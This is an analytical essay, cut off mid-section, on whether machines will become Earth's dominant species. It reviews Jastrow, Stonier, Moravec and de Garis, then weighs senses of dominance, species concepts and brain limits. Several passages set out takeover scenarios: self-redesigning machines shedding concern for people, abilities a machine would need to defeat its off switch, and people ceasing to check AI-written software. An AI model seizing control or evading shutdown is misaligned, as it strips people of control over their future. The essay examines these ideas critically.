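# Will Machines Become the Dominant Intelligent Species on Earth?

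## The argument as it was made in the 1980s

Between 1978 and 1989, four scientists argued in print that intelligent machines would overtake human beings as the leading intelligence on Earth. They were Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies; Tom Stonier, a biologist who had turned to writing about information and society; Hans Moravec, a roboticist; and Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who wanted to build artificial brains. Machine intelligence is the ability of an artificial system to do tasks that require thought when people do them. Today the term mostly refers to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the four expected the change to come through human-machine systems, in which people and machines do a task together as one unit. Such a system can be as small as one person with a computer or as large as an industrial society. Dominance, in its plainest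 sense, is the power to decide what happens to the Earth's resources and to other species, which people now have.

The idea was older than the computer. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper and suggested that people were breeding their own successors. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then spot further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence.

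### Partnership or succession

Jastrow was answering the more comfortable view of John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, who had asked in *Man and the Computer* (1972) whether the computer was a new species. A review in Creative Computing (1976) lists the traits he looked for: metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness. Kemeny thought the computer showed all of them, and he described its relation to people as a symbiosis. People would supply electricity, spare parts and the means of reproduction, computers would take care of human social and economic needs, and neither could survive without the other. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) had already applied the word to people and computers, on the model of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

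Turner (1973), reviewing *Man and the Computer*, found Kemeny's story convincing because it required only the general-purpose computers of the day, made a little cheaper and better connected. Kemeny held that computers do only what people tell them to, and that the 1960s had shown how hard it was to teach them any higher form of intelligence. He thought it was up to people whether the computer became a symbiote or a parasite, and that they needed "enough understanding and enough foresight" to keep the partnership beneficial.

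In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay that Time published in 1978, Jastrow wrote that machines and the best human minds would for a while make an "unbeatable combination of brute reasoning power and human intuition", but that the partnership would "not last very long".

His reason was a difference in rates. By his figures computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, which works out at a doubling about every two and a half years, and he saw no natural limit ahead. The human brain had not changed in gross size for 100,000 years, and a cranium of fixed size can hold only so much wiring. He added that the brain has a "wiring defect": it cannot take in several streams of information at once and act on them quickly. To the objection that computers have no drives, he replied that programmers can put drives in, as Arthur Samuel had when he made two checkers-playing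 computers think further ahead whenever they were losing. Jastrow concluded that a new species would arise out of man, and that it was "more likely to be made of silicon" than of flesh. (His sense of "very long" is hard to pin down, since he also thought the history of life pointed to about a million years for the new species to evolve.)

If one quantity grows exponentially without limit and another stands still, the first must pass the second, however far behind it starts. Jastrow's case therefore depends on assumptions he does not defend. One is that computer power measures intelligence. He was generous in crediting the best computers of 1978 with the ability to follow an argument and write pleasing poetry. Moravec, who worked with such machines, wrote in the same year that they were "much stupider than people in most areas". A second assumption is that a partnership ends once one partner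 becomes cleverer. Kemeny's human partners contribute upkeep and purposes. Even a slower mind can keep contributing these until the machine can get them elsewhere, and Jastrow gives no reason why it soon would.

He developed the theme in a book, *The Enchanted Loom*, using the fossil record, which he said showed a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals". He concluded that mankind was "destined to have a still more intelligent successor". The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that any such trend existed in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He argued that most multicellular creatures are insects, which have prospered without becoming more intelligent, and that bacteria and blue-green algae were almost the only life on Earth for five-sixths of life's history. Life, he wrote, is a bush with millions of branches, and one twig that happens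 to end in a large brain is not evidence of an overall direction.

Gould's other objection is stronger, because it would hold even if Jastrow were right about the fossils. Evolution works through genealogy, by reproduction with error and natural selection, and, as Gould wrote, "Computers do not breed." Any direction that natural selection gives to living things is therefore no evidence of where industry is heading. Yet Gould found it conceivable that wit and insight need only a vast increase in the number and connectivity of circuits, and he called silicon chips "the agents of our future irrelevance". He thought machines could succeed us, in what he called a true discontinuity in the Earth's history, but he rejected the argument that they must.

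### People with computers and people without

In *Thinking about thinking machines*, Stonier (1984) expected the first contest to be between two groups of people. He compared the computer with the steam engine, with farming, with the first weapons of our pre-human ancestors and with the origin of life. He based his claim about dominance on the comparison with weapons. When hominids took up weapons several million years ago, their behavior changed before their anatomy did, and the new behavior let them hunt large game and set them apart from the other primates. Stonier expected something similar of children who grew up with computers. They would learn from good software at home, search databases around the world and write their own programs, and so become more precise and logical and understand the world better. Together, these gains would set them apart "almost to the extent of being a new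 sub-species", which he proposed to call *Homo sapiens cerebrus*.

Stonier predicted that the members of this group would "survive, prosper, and in due course dominate" everyone who did without the new technology. His evidence was the historical generalization that those who develop and use new technologies skillfully have always come out on top. He offered no measurement of what computers did for children's minds. The Latin name suggests a biological difference, but *cerebrus* differs from everyone else in schooling and equipment. Stonier also expected home computers to be cheap, and if nearly everyone used them, there would be few people left to dominate. Pask and Curran (1982), in *Micro Man*, had announced a new species on similar grounds, citing the changing relationship between people and their machines. The lasting part of Stonier's idea is his question of how people with machines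 would fare against people without them, which is separate from how people would fare against machines.

He pointed out that no steam engine had ever designed another steam engine, whereas engineers already used computers to design the next generation of computers. He asked whether computers would one day outdo their human designers and then copy themselves without human help, and he plainly expected that they would. He thought machine intelligence would develop inside human society, much as the first self-replicating molecules had formed in the primordial soup. By 1988 he was writing that advanced machine intelligence, mixed with the individual and communal intelligence of human beings, would end the human species as we know it.

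Stonier seems to have meant transformation by this, although it sounds like extinction. In *Beyond Information* (1992), he writes of the species progressing into a form that people today would not recognize as human. He predicted both that people would use computers to dominate other people and that computers would be able to do without human help, but he did not work out what would happen to the users once the machines no longer needed them. In 1984 he said outright that the relationship between human and machine intelligence was the open question.

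### Machines as heirs

Moravec gave the fullest version of the argument. In 1978 he was finishing a thesis on a robot that could see at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He disagreed with the lab's founder, John McCarthy, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec recalled that computer vision had convinced him otherwise, because his computer needed hours to match the views from two eyes. He thought the bottleneck was hardware, which he could estimate.

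Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, defined the power of any computing device by the number of different states it could move to next and the time the move took:

compute power = log₂ N / t

Here N is the number of equally likely next states and t is the time in seconds, so the result is in bits per second. He assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and got 40 × 10¹² bits per second. The figure for a PDP-10, the computer that many AI researchers then used, was about 10⁷. The brain's figure was a few million times higher, which he rounded to a million. Computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since the 1950s, so in twenty more years it would be 10,000 times cheaper, and a very large budget could pay for a human-equivalent machine.

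As a check, Moravec compared programs that process images with the retina and the visual cortex, and found that the cortex was 100,000 times faster. He credited the cortex with 10,000 retinal operations a second, which makes 36 million an hour, but he mistakenly wrote 3 million. The error matters little, because at his rate of progress computers gain a factor of ten in five years. A more serious limit is that the formula counts possible states, which does not establish whether anyone can write the program. He admitted that this was controversial, but answered that high intelligence had evolved several times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, so it could not depend on some wildly improbable leap. This is a better use of the fossil record than Jastrow's, because it requires only that intelligence evolved repeatedly, not that it followed a trend. It shows that intelligence is not a fluke, but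 not that engineers will find it in a few decades.

He then argued on economic grounds that intelligent machines, however benevolent, threaten human existence because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". They cost less to make and maintain, they do not tire, and their makers can fit them to the job. Their advantage is larger still away from the Earth's surface. The Apollo project put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while the Viking project put machines on Mars for one billion.

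Moravec thought that no one would really be free to refuse to build intelligent machines. "Societies and economies are as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as biological organisms," he wrote, and those that expand fastest dominate sooner or later. He argued that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would stop mattering. If all of humanity stopped, a plague or asteroid would eventually wipe it out. This partly answers Gould's point that computers do not breed, because the competitors are societies, and a society can spread its machines without any machine having offspring. But the argument depends on rivals being unable to make a binding agreement to hold back, a prospect Moravec dismissed in a phrase as an "evil and unlikely miracle".

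He also described machines that would reproduce. Solar-powered robots in the asteroids would mine raw material for automatic factories, the factories would make parts, and other robots would assemble the parts into more robots and factories. If the system reproduces faster than it wears out, it grows exponentially. Because it costs so much to keep people alive in space, the number of machines per person would rise there first. "Humans will not necessarily become fewer, but the machines will multiply faster," he wrote. He predicted that in time "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

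Moravec offered one way out for people who minded being left behind. A robot surgeon would model a person's brain about a hundred neurons at a time, replacing each group of living cells with its model until the whole mind ran on a computer. Such a model of a particular brain is now called a whole brain emulation. The patient could then think a thousand times faster and make copies of himself. Humans in their present form would still not be in charge, and Moravec expected the transferred minds to trade memories so freely that the "very concept of you will become fuzzy."

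Ten years later, Moravec (1989) called the whole process a "genetic takeover" in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, a paper from a 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. The term comes from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals. In his theory, as described by *The Origin of Life*, a website about it, one organism can carry more than one kind of heritable material. Organic molecules could therefore start out inside a clay-based organism, become good at carrying heredity themselves, and make the clay unnecessary.

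Moravec compared human genes to the clay. People already inherit much that is not in their genes, including languages, techniques and libraries, and they store more and more of it in machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec conceded that this culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings". The takeover would be complete when machines could manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Human DNA would then be "out of a job", as culture passed from one generation of machines to the next.

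The thesis is about what carries the inheritance, not about hostile robots, and it would come true even if the machines were devoted to their makers. A hostile review in Mediamatic called Moravec "basically religious" and complained that nothing made his grand ideas more likely than any others. That criticism is fair to the clay story, which is an analogy and proves nothing about robots, but less fair to the argument of 1978, where he named costs, competitors and a rate of growth, all of which others could check.

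### "Dominant species"

By August 1988 the subject was familiar enough for Longuet-Higgins (1988) to begin *Mental Processes* by asking whether an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" was about to displace us or whether the fear came from an inflamed imagination. De Garis (1990) put the question most bluntly in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which he wrote in May 1989. He predicted that the leading issue in world politics would become "Who or what is to be dominant species on this planet - human beings ...", where "artilect" was his word for an artificial intellect.

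He began, like Jastrow, from physical limits. Signals in nerves travel at hundreds of meters per second, while signals in electronics travel at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster. Genes fix the architecture of a brain, but an artilect could add components with no obvious limit and test new designs on itself. Each redesign would make the next one better and quicker, until people seemed to artilects the way mice seem to people.

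The original part of the article is about how such a machine would judge changes to itself. De Garis argued that every mind has top-level structures that nothing above them evaluates. If an artilect alters those, it has no higher standard by which to judge the result. Living things have faced the same problem, and their only test has been survival. Artilects might have to rely on that test too, in which case they would develop by Darwinian evolution, with random changes and the survivors kept. Any sympathy for human beings that the builders had put in could then gradually disappear, and people would not be intelligent enough to notice. As a comparison, he noted that people feel no qualms about killing mosquitoes.

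De Garis hedged this step, writing that it was "just possible" that artilects had no alternative. They may well have one, because a machine can judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now, and refuse any change that would defeat them. A machine that cared for people would therefore have a reason to keep caring for them. His argument also relies partly on his definition of artilects, which excludes the obedient intelligent machines he accepted engineers would build. The danger he describes therefore depends on someone choosing to build, or failing to prevent, the kind that rewrites itself.

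De Garis thought military rivalry would drive countries to build artilects. Each power would fear the other side's "soldier robots", and no world state would exist in time to enforce a ban. Moravec saw this pressure as a fact of nature, but de Garis took it as a reason to set up at least a skeleton world government within a generation. He was not sure a ban should last forever, and he expected the dispute between supporters and opponents of building artilects to end in war.

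### The common argument

None of these authors set out the case as a numbered proof, but their reasoning fits together into five premises:

1. Machine intelligence can pass the limits of the human brain.
2. Human-machine systems outcompete unaided humans, that is, people who think and work without intelligent machines.
3. Within such systems, the machine part comes to do the decisive work.
4. Machines become able to reproduce and improve without people, and selection favors them.
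5. Competition moves resources and control to the machines.

If all five hold, machines end up with the decisive say that people have now. Only Moravec asserted every one of them.

| Premise | Jastrow | Stonier | Moravec | de Garis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines pass the brain's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Human-machine systems beat unaided humans | Yes, for a time | Yes, his main claim about dominance | Yes, for whole societies | Plays no part |
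| 3. The machine part does the decisive work | Yes, with little argument | Left open | Yes, as machines per person rise | Plays no part |
| 4. Machines reproduce and improve alone, and selection favors them | A silicon species, with no mechanism | Replication yes, selection among machines no | Yes | Yes, through self-redesign |
| 5. Competition shifts resources and control to machines | Not argued | Control shifts to computer users | Yes | Rivalry gets them built; superior intellect does the rest |

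Kemeny disagrees with the others at premise 3. He could grant that people with computers outdo people without them, and even that computers surpass the brain in some respects, and still expect a lasting partnership, as long as people contribute something the machines cannot supply for themselves. In his account, people provide the electricity, the spare parts and the reproduction. If premise 4 holds, machines would no longer need people for these most obvious contributions. They would then have no material reason to stay in the partnership, although their makers may have given them other reasons.

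De Garis reaches the conclusion without premises 2 and 3, because his artilects do not grow out of teams of people and computers. Evidence about how well such teams work would not affect his argument, but it would matter a great deal to Stonier, who expected the change to happen within human society and through it.

They also disagreed about how much choice people have. Kemeny thought people could control the outcome. De Garis thought they might be able to, if governments acted together and soon. Stonier called the process irreversible but saw no reason to hurry it. Moravec believed that competition had already settled the matter, and he asked his readers whether, being mortal, they shouldn't rejoice to see their culture become "as robust as possible".

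## What it would mean for machines to be the dominant species

The scientists of the 1980s meant at least four different things when they predicted that machines would dominate. Jastrow meant superior intelligence. Moravec predicted that machines would multiply faster than people, which is dominance in numbers, and that they would come to maintain and reproduce themselves, which is self-sufficiency. De Garis worried about control. Each can occur without the others, so machines may become dominant in one sense but not in another.

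### Four senses of dominance

Bacteria are dominant by quantity. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, though that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that people contain 0.06 billion tonnes. Bacteria can also survive without other life, as they did for most of the history of life. But they cannot think or make decisions.

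The biologist E. O. Wilson called ants and other insects "the little things that run the world". Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, review a census that put the number of ants at 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for every living person. Together these ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as humanity. Some earlier estimates were as high as 100 million tonnes, which would have made ants heavier than people. For years nobody knew whether ants or people weighed more, but this uncertainty didn't affect anyone's opinion about which were in charge of the Earth. Wilson's phrase is true in the sense that soils and food webs depend on ants, but people, unlike ants, often choose what happens to forests.

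By Bar-On and colleagues' figures, crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than 160 times as much as the people who grow them. People clear land for crops, water them and kill their competitors, so an observer who looked only at who works for whom might conclude that people serve crops and that crops benefit greatly from it.

In 1980 a team working for NASA on self-replicating factories repeated a similar joke about machines. They wrote that a biologist from another planet studying Los Angeles might decide that the car was the Earth's dominant life form and that people were its detachable brains and reproductive organs. He might even think many of the people were redundant, since the city's human population had stayed about level for a decade while the number of cars kept increasing.

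The visitor would be right about quantity. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's 1.3 billion cars weigh about 2 billion tonnes, while all living people weigh 0.43 billion. Human transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts. The paper puts the energy people spend on walking at 50 gigawatts, a tenth of what they eat, so vehicles use roughly eight times as much energy as people take in as food. On the same estimates, fish use as much energy swimming as all human transport does. But energy use cannot settle whether cars or their drivers are in charge, because it is unclear which of them to credit with the fuel, and crediting the driver already assumes that the driver is in charge.

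A corporation has a good deal of control but is not self-sufficient. It owns land, hires and dismisses people, and outlives its founders, but until recently it could act only through people. It can also be more capable than any of its members, none of whom could design an airliner alone.

The AI systems of 2026 outdo most people at some mental tasks and fall short at others. Measuring them by mass makes little sense, because a program has no mass and the computers that run it may also do other work. People still make the chips, keep the power on, and have the final say over which systems to build and run.

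| | Most intelligent? | Mass or energy use | In control? | Self-sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | At many tasks, no longer at all | 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon; 0.43 billion tonnes live weight | Yes, over other species | No, they need plants and microbes |
| Bacteria | No | 70 billion tonnes of carbon | No | Yes |
| Ants | No | 0.012 billion tonnes of carbon | No | They need plants, but not people |
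| Crops | No | 10 billion tonnes of carbon | No | Most need people to tend them |
| Cars | No | 2 billion tonnes total weight; most of the traffic behind transport's 4,000 gigawatts | No | No |
| Corporations | More capable than any one member at some tasks | No separate figure, since they consist of people and property | Yes, in part | No |
| AI systems of 2026 | At some tasks | No meaningful mass; a small share of the world's electricity | No | No |

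### Why control carries the argument

People make up about a hundredth of one percent of the living mass on Earth. Yet Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of plants is about half what it was before civilization, and that the mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before extinctions of large animals began some 50,000 years ago. Livestock now outweigh wild mammals about fourteen to one. These figures result from what people do, and in the case of livestock from what people want, rather than from the size of the human population or its self-sufficiency.

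Influence and control are different, though. The hunters who helped kill off the large mammals probably didn't intend to, and the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen didn't intend that either. A group controls an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the group wanted something else. Its control is decisive if it gets its way even when others want something different. People have this kind of control over cattle, which exist in their present numbers because people like beef and milk.

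Having the decisive say over the Earth's resources is the sense of dominance that matters for the argument of the 1980s, because it affects what happens to people. If machines outweighed people or used more energy, as they already do in Los Angeles, people's lives need not change much. Machines that were cleverer than people but did as people asked would be excellent servants. A self-sufficient colony of machines on an asteroid could leave life on Earth as it was. But if machines had the decisive say over the Earth's resources, how well people lived would depend on how the machines used that power, even if the machines were few and still needed people to repair them.

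Self-sufficiency still matters because it affects who can be overruled. Dependence limits a species' control only when those it depends on can withhold what they provide. People would starve without crops, but crops have no control over people because a crop cannot refuse to grow in order to get something. As long as machines depend on human work for their power and spare parts, people have a way to stop them by acting together to refuse that work. That check disappears if machines learn to supply themselves.

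People can also lose control without anything else gaining it. A resident of Los Angeles may find it nearly impossible to live without a car, even though cars don't want anything. The NASA team asked whether society could unplug all its computers, and thought that undoing the Industrial Revolution would by then have killed hundreds of millions of people. Warwick (1997), a British professor of cybernetics, made a similar point in the newspaper article *Come in humans, your time is up*, where he described the internet as too big and too necessary to switch off. These examples are good evidence that people become dependent on their machines, but they don't show that the machines are in charge. For that, the machines would have to make choices, and those choices would have to prevail.

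### Whether machines can be a species

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* entry, and Darwin thought the difficulty came from "trying to define the indefinable". The best-known definition, the biological species concept, describes a species as a group of organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Programs are copied without interbreeding, so they don't meet this definition. But neither do bacteria and a great many plants, fungi and insects. Most reproduction on Earth is asexual, so requiring interbreeding would exclude most living things as well as machines.

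Some programs have more than one parent. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and engineers sometimes merge two or more models by combining their weights. This usually works only between models of the same design, a limit a little like the one between species that cannot interbreed. Engineers can avoid this limit by distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of another model of any design. The nearest natural parallel is among microbes, which often pick up genes from unrelated neighbors. Different parts of a microbe's genome then have different histories, so microbiologists classify it differently depending on which genes they look at.

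Another approach defines a species by descent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Some were fine-tunes, which developers had trained further for their own purposes, and many were compressed copies. Models from the same family resembled one another more than randomly chosen models did.

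But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes in each copy would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. The likely explanation is that developers keep making the same changes on purpose, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. This finding tells us a limited amount about the models themselves, because the "DNA" that Laufer and colleagues compared was mostly descriptive labels, such as a model's license, language and task. They also left out merged models so that every model would have a single parent, which made the family trees somewhat neater than they would otherwise have been.

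The biologist Kevin de Queiroz has tried to unite the rival definitions by describing species as "separately evolving metapopulation lineages", where a metapopulation is a set of connected populations. A lineage can meet this definition even if people direct its evolution. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and dogs are as real a biological group as wolves. A family of models that descends from one ancestor and changes over generations might also qualify, if it stays separate enough from other families.

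Machines in general cannot qualify as a species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an organism belongs to its species by descent, not resemblance, so biologists do not count all tree-nesting animals as one species. "Machine intelligence" likewise groups things by what they can do, and two companies that each train a model from scratch produce two separate lineages. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser idea of inheritance, in which a model can inherit its design, training recipe or dataset as well as its weights. That would connect many more models, but a model could then have dozens of parents, and lineages would be harder to tell apart. Developers can also bring back an abandoned version of a model years later, exactly as it was, if someone has kept the file, which is not possible with any animal.

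An undated article in Prospect set a different standard, under which AI becomes a new species once computers run the factories that make computers and also supply their own energy. Biology does not require a species to be self-sufficient in this way. Maize can barely seed itself without a farmer, and a tapeworm cannot live without a host. Self-sufficiency matters to the argument for a different reason. The article also observes that when two species occupy the same niche, one usually ousts the other, and that computers are now everywhere people are. But species can share a place without sharing a niche, as cattle and the birds that follow them do when they use the same field for different things. Whether machines and people need the same scarce resources is an economic question, and calling machines a species does not answer it.

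If "species" is only a metaphor, natural history no longer supports the argument, as Gould had objected to Jastrow. The metaphor also encourages people to imagine machines as one side in a contest, with a shared interest in winning. Two models built by rival firms may have no common ancestor and no reason to help each other, so anyone who expects them to act together has to explain why they would. Even if machines were literally a species, they might not be united, since members of real species constantly fight each other. But machines could still, in principle, have the decisive say over large parts of the Earth, as empires have had without being species.

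### Four ways for people and machines to live together

The NASA team thought self-replicating machines would amount to an alien race, and listed four possible outcomes. People could dominate the machines, the machines could dominate people, the two could coexist as separate species, or they could form a symbiosis, a close association between different kinds of organism. The team found symbiosis the most exciting. They imagined people living inside a vast habitat that copied itself whenever it filled up. Humanity could then spread through space and in effect become immortal, but only as part of a larger system.

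These four alternatives can overlap. Domination is about who decides, while coexistence and symbiosis are about how closely the parties live and what they do for each other, so one party can be dominant in either arrangement. Chimpanzees and people mostly live apart, but chimpanzees keep their forests only where people let them. Similarly, machines and people could live apart for as long as the stronger side had no use for what the weaker side had.

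Symbioses range from evenly balanced to very lopsided. Neither a flower nor the insect that pollinates it controls the other, because neither has a plan for the two of them. Cattle and people also live in a sort of symbiosis, and in numbers cattle have done very well from it. Livestock together contain more carbon than people do, and they get food, shelter and protection from predators, but they have no say in when they breed or die. The NASA team quoted an earlier writer, Ralph Burhoe, who wondered whether people would become "contented cows" or household pets in a kingdom of computers. In either role, people would be living in symbiosis with machines that dominated them.

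A symbiosis has a dominant partner if one side regularly gets its way when the two want different things. Being able to leave usually helps a partner get its way. People had a strong position in Kemeny's version because the computers of his day wanted nothing and people could have turned them off, though this would have done them great harm. The balance is harder to judge in the self-copying habitat. If the residents decide where it goes and when it copies itself, they are in charge. If the habitat makes those decisions and the residents cannot survive outside it, they are closer to Burhoe's cows, however comfortable they may be. The NASA team did not say which arrangement they had in mind. "Symbiosis" fits both, so calling the future a partnership does not settle whether people or machines would be dominant.

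### From intelligence to control

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) put the old argument to a wide readership. His pet rabbit had bitten his finger by accident. A tiger would have killed him, which is why, he wrote, people mostly keep pets that are weaker than they are. He argued that people have never had to apply this rule to intelligence because they have always been the most intelligent thing around, but that this will stop being true within a couple of years and arguably already has. In his view, people will spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger", and humanity mostly does not control its destiny.

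Smith concedes that intelligence has no agreed measure and that people still do some mental tasks better than AI. His evidence is that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve some open problems in mathematics and get top marks in graduate courses, all things most people can't do. To the objection that AI does not really think, he answers that a submarine doesn't paddle its fins either, but still outpaces any fish. That reply is fair, since the question here is about what machines can do. But he compares AI with most individual people, and no individual dominates the Earth. Humanity does so through institutions, division of labor and tools, which can now include AI.

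Even if he is right about intelligence, his own comparison shows why control does not follow. A tiger can easily kill an unarmed person in a locked room, but tigers do not rule the Earth. They live in the reserves and zoos that people have left to them. The comparison supports a warning that something powerful and nearby may be dangerous, but not the stronger claim that it will decide humanity's future.

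Smith could reply that people overcame tigers by being cleverer, so anything cleverer than people should overcome people. Warwick made this argument in 1997. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, he wrote, so intelligence must be what keeps people on top, and more intelligent machines will take their place. But people and tigers both have bodies that feed and repair themselves, and both act for their own purposes. Intelligence may well decide a contest between parties that are alike in these ways. A machine may differ from people in all of them, so the contest with tigers is a poor guide to how a machine would fare.

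Warwick and Smith both rely on more than intelligence to explain how machines could gain control. Warwick wrote that if a superhuman with a thousand times normal brainpower were born, people could probably give it the "concrete wellington treatment" and drop it in the Thames. He thought machines would be harder to deal with because they would be spread across networks, control weapons and do work that people depended on too much to stop. Smith expects heavy investment in robotics to give AI more control of the physical world, and expects AI to act for longer periods with fewer human decisions.

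The missing premise is that the more intelligent party will obtain the means to act, and that the others will be unable or unwilling to take them back. This becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence grows, because a machine far cleverer than any person might get whatever means it lacked by earning money, winning people over or inventing things. It would also need aims that it pursued against people's wishes, and a way to avoid being switched off. The NASA team thought that a machine would need at least four abilities to defeat its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and reconfiguring its own hardware. They left open whether these would be enough. A mathematics exam result is not specific evidence about any of these abilities.

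People might also hand control to machines, even if the machines had no hostile aims and were not much more intelligent than people. Smith reports that human engineers still check the software that AI writes, but he expects the checking to stop being worthwhile as the software improves. If firms then stop checking, people will have given up control over what much of their software does.

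## Whether machine intelligence can pass the limits of the brain

All four scientists of the 1980s assumed that machine intelligence can pass the limits of the human brain. Machines had already done so in a narrow sense before any of them wrote, since a pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division. But to become dominant, machines would have to pass people at most of the abilities that give people control of the Earth, such as planning, inventing, persuading and making things.

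The best general reason to expect machine intelligence to pass the brain's limits is that brains exist. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with early aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled until they had engines with enough power for their weight. Within a few decades, aircraft far surpassed birds. He reasoned that if natural selection could produce a design, engineers could eventually produce one as good. This is a strong argument that machines can match the brain, unless the brain relies on something engineers cannot reproduce. It is a weaker argument that they can surpass the brain in everything, since airplanes are faster than swallows and carry more but still can't land on a twig or get their energy by catching insects.

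### The limits the 1980s authors named

Jastrow named the skull as the main limit on the brain. He was wrong to tell readers of Time that the brain had kept the same gross size for 100,000 years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen studies of fossil braincases and found that brains were still growing until about 10,000 years ago. Since then they have shrunk by about 10 percent, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain Anatomy*. The cause is unclear. The evolutionary model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reproduces a loss of only about 20 grams, and it has the loss starting about 180,000 years ago, which is far too early.

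*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) describes the earlier growth in brain size as a fourfold increase over seven million years, which came in irregular episodes in at least three separate lineages of the genus *Homo*.

The recent shrinkage poses another problem for Jastrow, because people invented farming, writing and the computer during those 10,000 years. Brain size is therefore a poor guide to what people can do. They kept much of what they gained outside the skull, in books, tools and institutions. The skull still limits how much one person can know and keep in mind, but a machine that could read all the same books would not have that limit.

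De Garis's main limit on the brain was the speed of nerve signals, which de Garis put at hundreds of meters per second. That estimate was far too high. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements from 74 epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains before surgery. Doctors gave a small electric pulse at one place, and the researchers timed the response at another. In adults, the signals traveled at about 3 to 6 meters per second along the long connections between regions and 2 to 3 along short ones. These times include the reaction of the cells at the far end, so the fibers are somewhat faster. Light in an optical fiber travels about forty million times as fast as the measured signals.

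This gap most clearly affects size. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel between distant regions of an adult's brain. In that time, light in a fiber travels about 5,000 kilometers, farther than from New York to Los Angeles. A machine could therefore span a continent, and signals between its parts would take no longer than signals across a brain. Bigger brains, however, are slower. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. A larger human brain would have longer delays even if evolution found a way to get larger heads through the birth canal.

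But faster signals do not speed up thought in proportion, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by running billions of them at once. The AI systems of 2026 write perhaps a hundred times faster than a person types, which is far less than forty million times.

De Garis also wrote that genes fix the brain's architecture, but they fix only the overall plan. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons. The genome is too small to specify all their connections, so learning has to determine most of the details, a process he compared to carving a statue from a block of marble. The brain also keeps changing into adulthood. Among the patients of van Blooijs and colleagues, signals traveled about twice as fast in adults as in children, and kept speeding up until at least the age of 30.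 Still, nobody can add a second cortex, whereas a company can enlarge a machine by buying more chips.

The firmest advantage of machines is that their skills can be copied. Moravec noted that animals learn individually, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another. Developers spent months or years training the speech programs of the 1990s, and then every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. AI companies now do this on a much larger scale, training a model once and running thousands of copies. A surgeon's students, by contrast, each need years to acquire her skill. This difference does not depend on any forecast about hardware, and nothing in neuroscience since the 1980s has reduced it.

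### What brains do better

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over the first twenty years of life. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, lists 30.8 million hours of training on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At 700 watts, that is about 22 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run 6,000 brains for those twenty years. The comparison slightly favors the brain, because it leaves out the energy needed for a person's body, home and teachers, and because Meta can copy the finished model. With more than 6,000 copies in use, the training energy per copy is less than one brain uses in those twenty years. Each copy also needs power to run, and the brain is very efficient there too.

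People also learn from less data than language models do. Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Warstadt and colleagues (2023). The difference looks smaller if we also count what children see. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models have through text.

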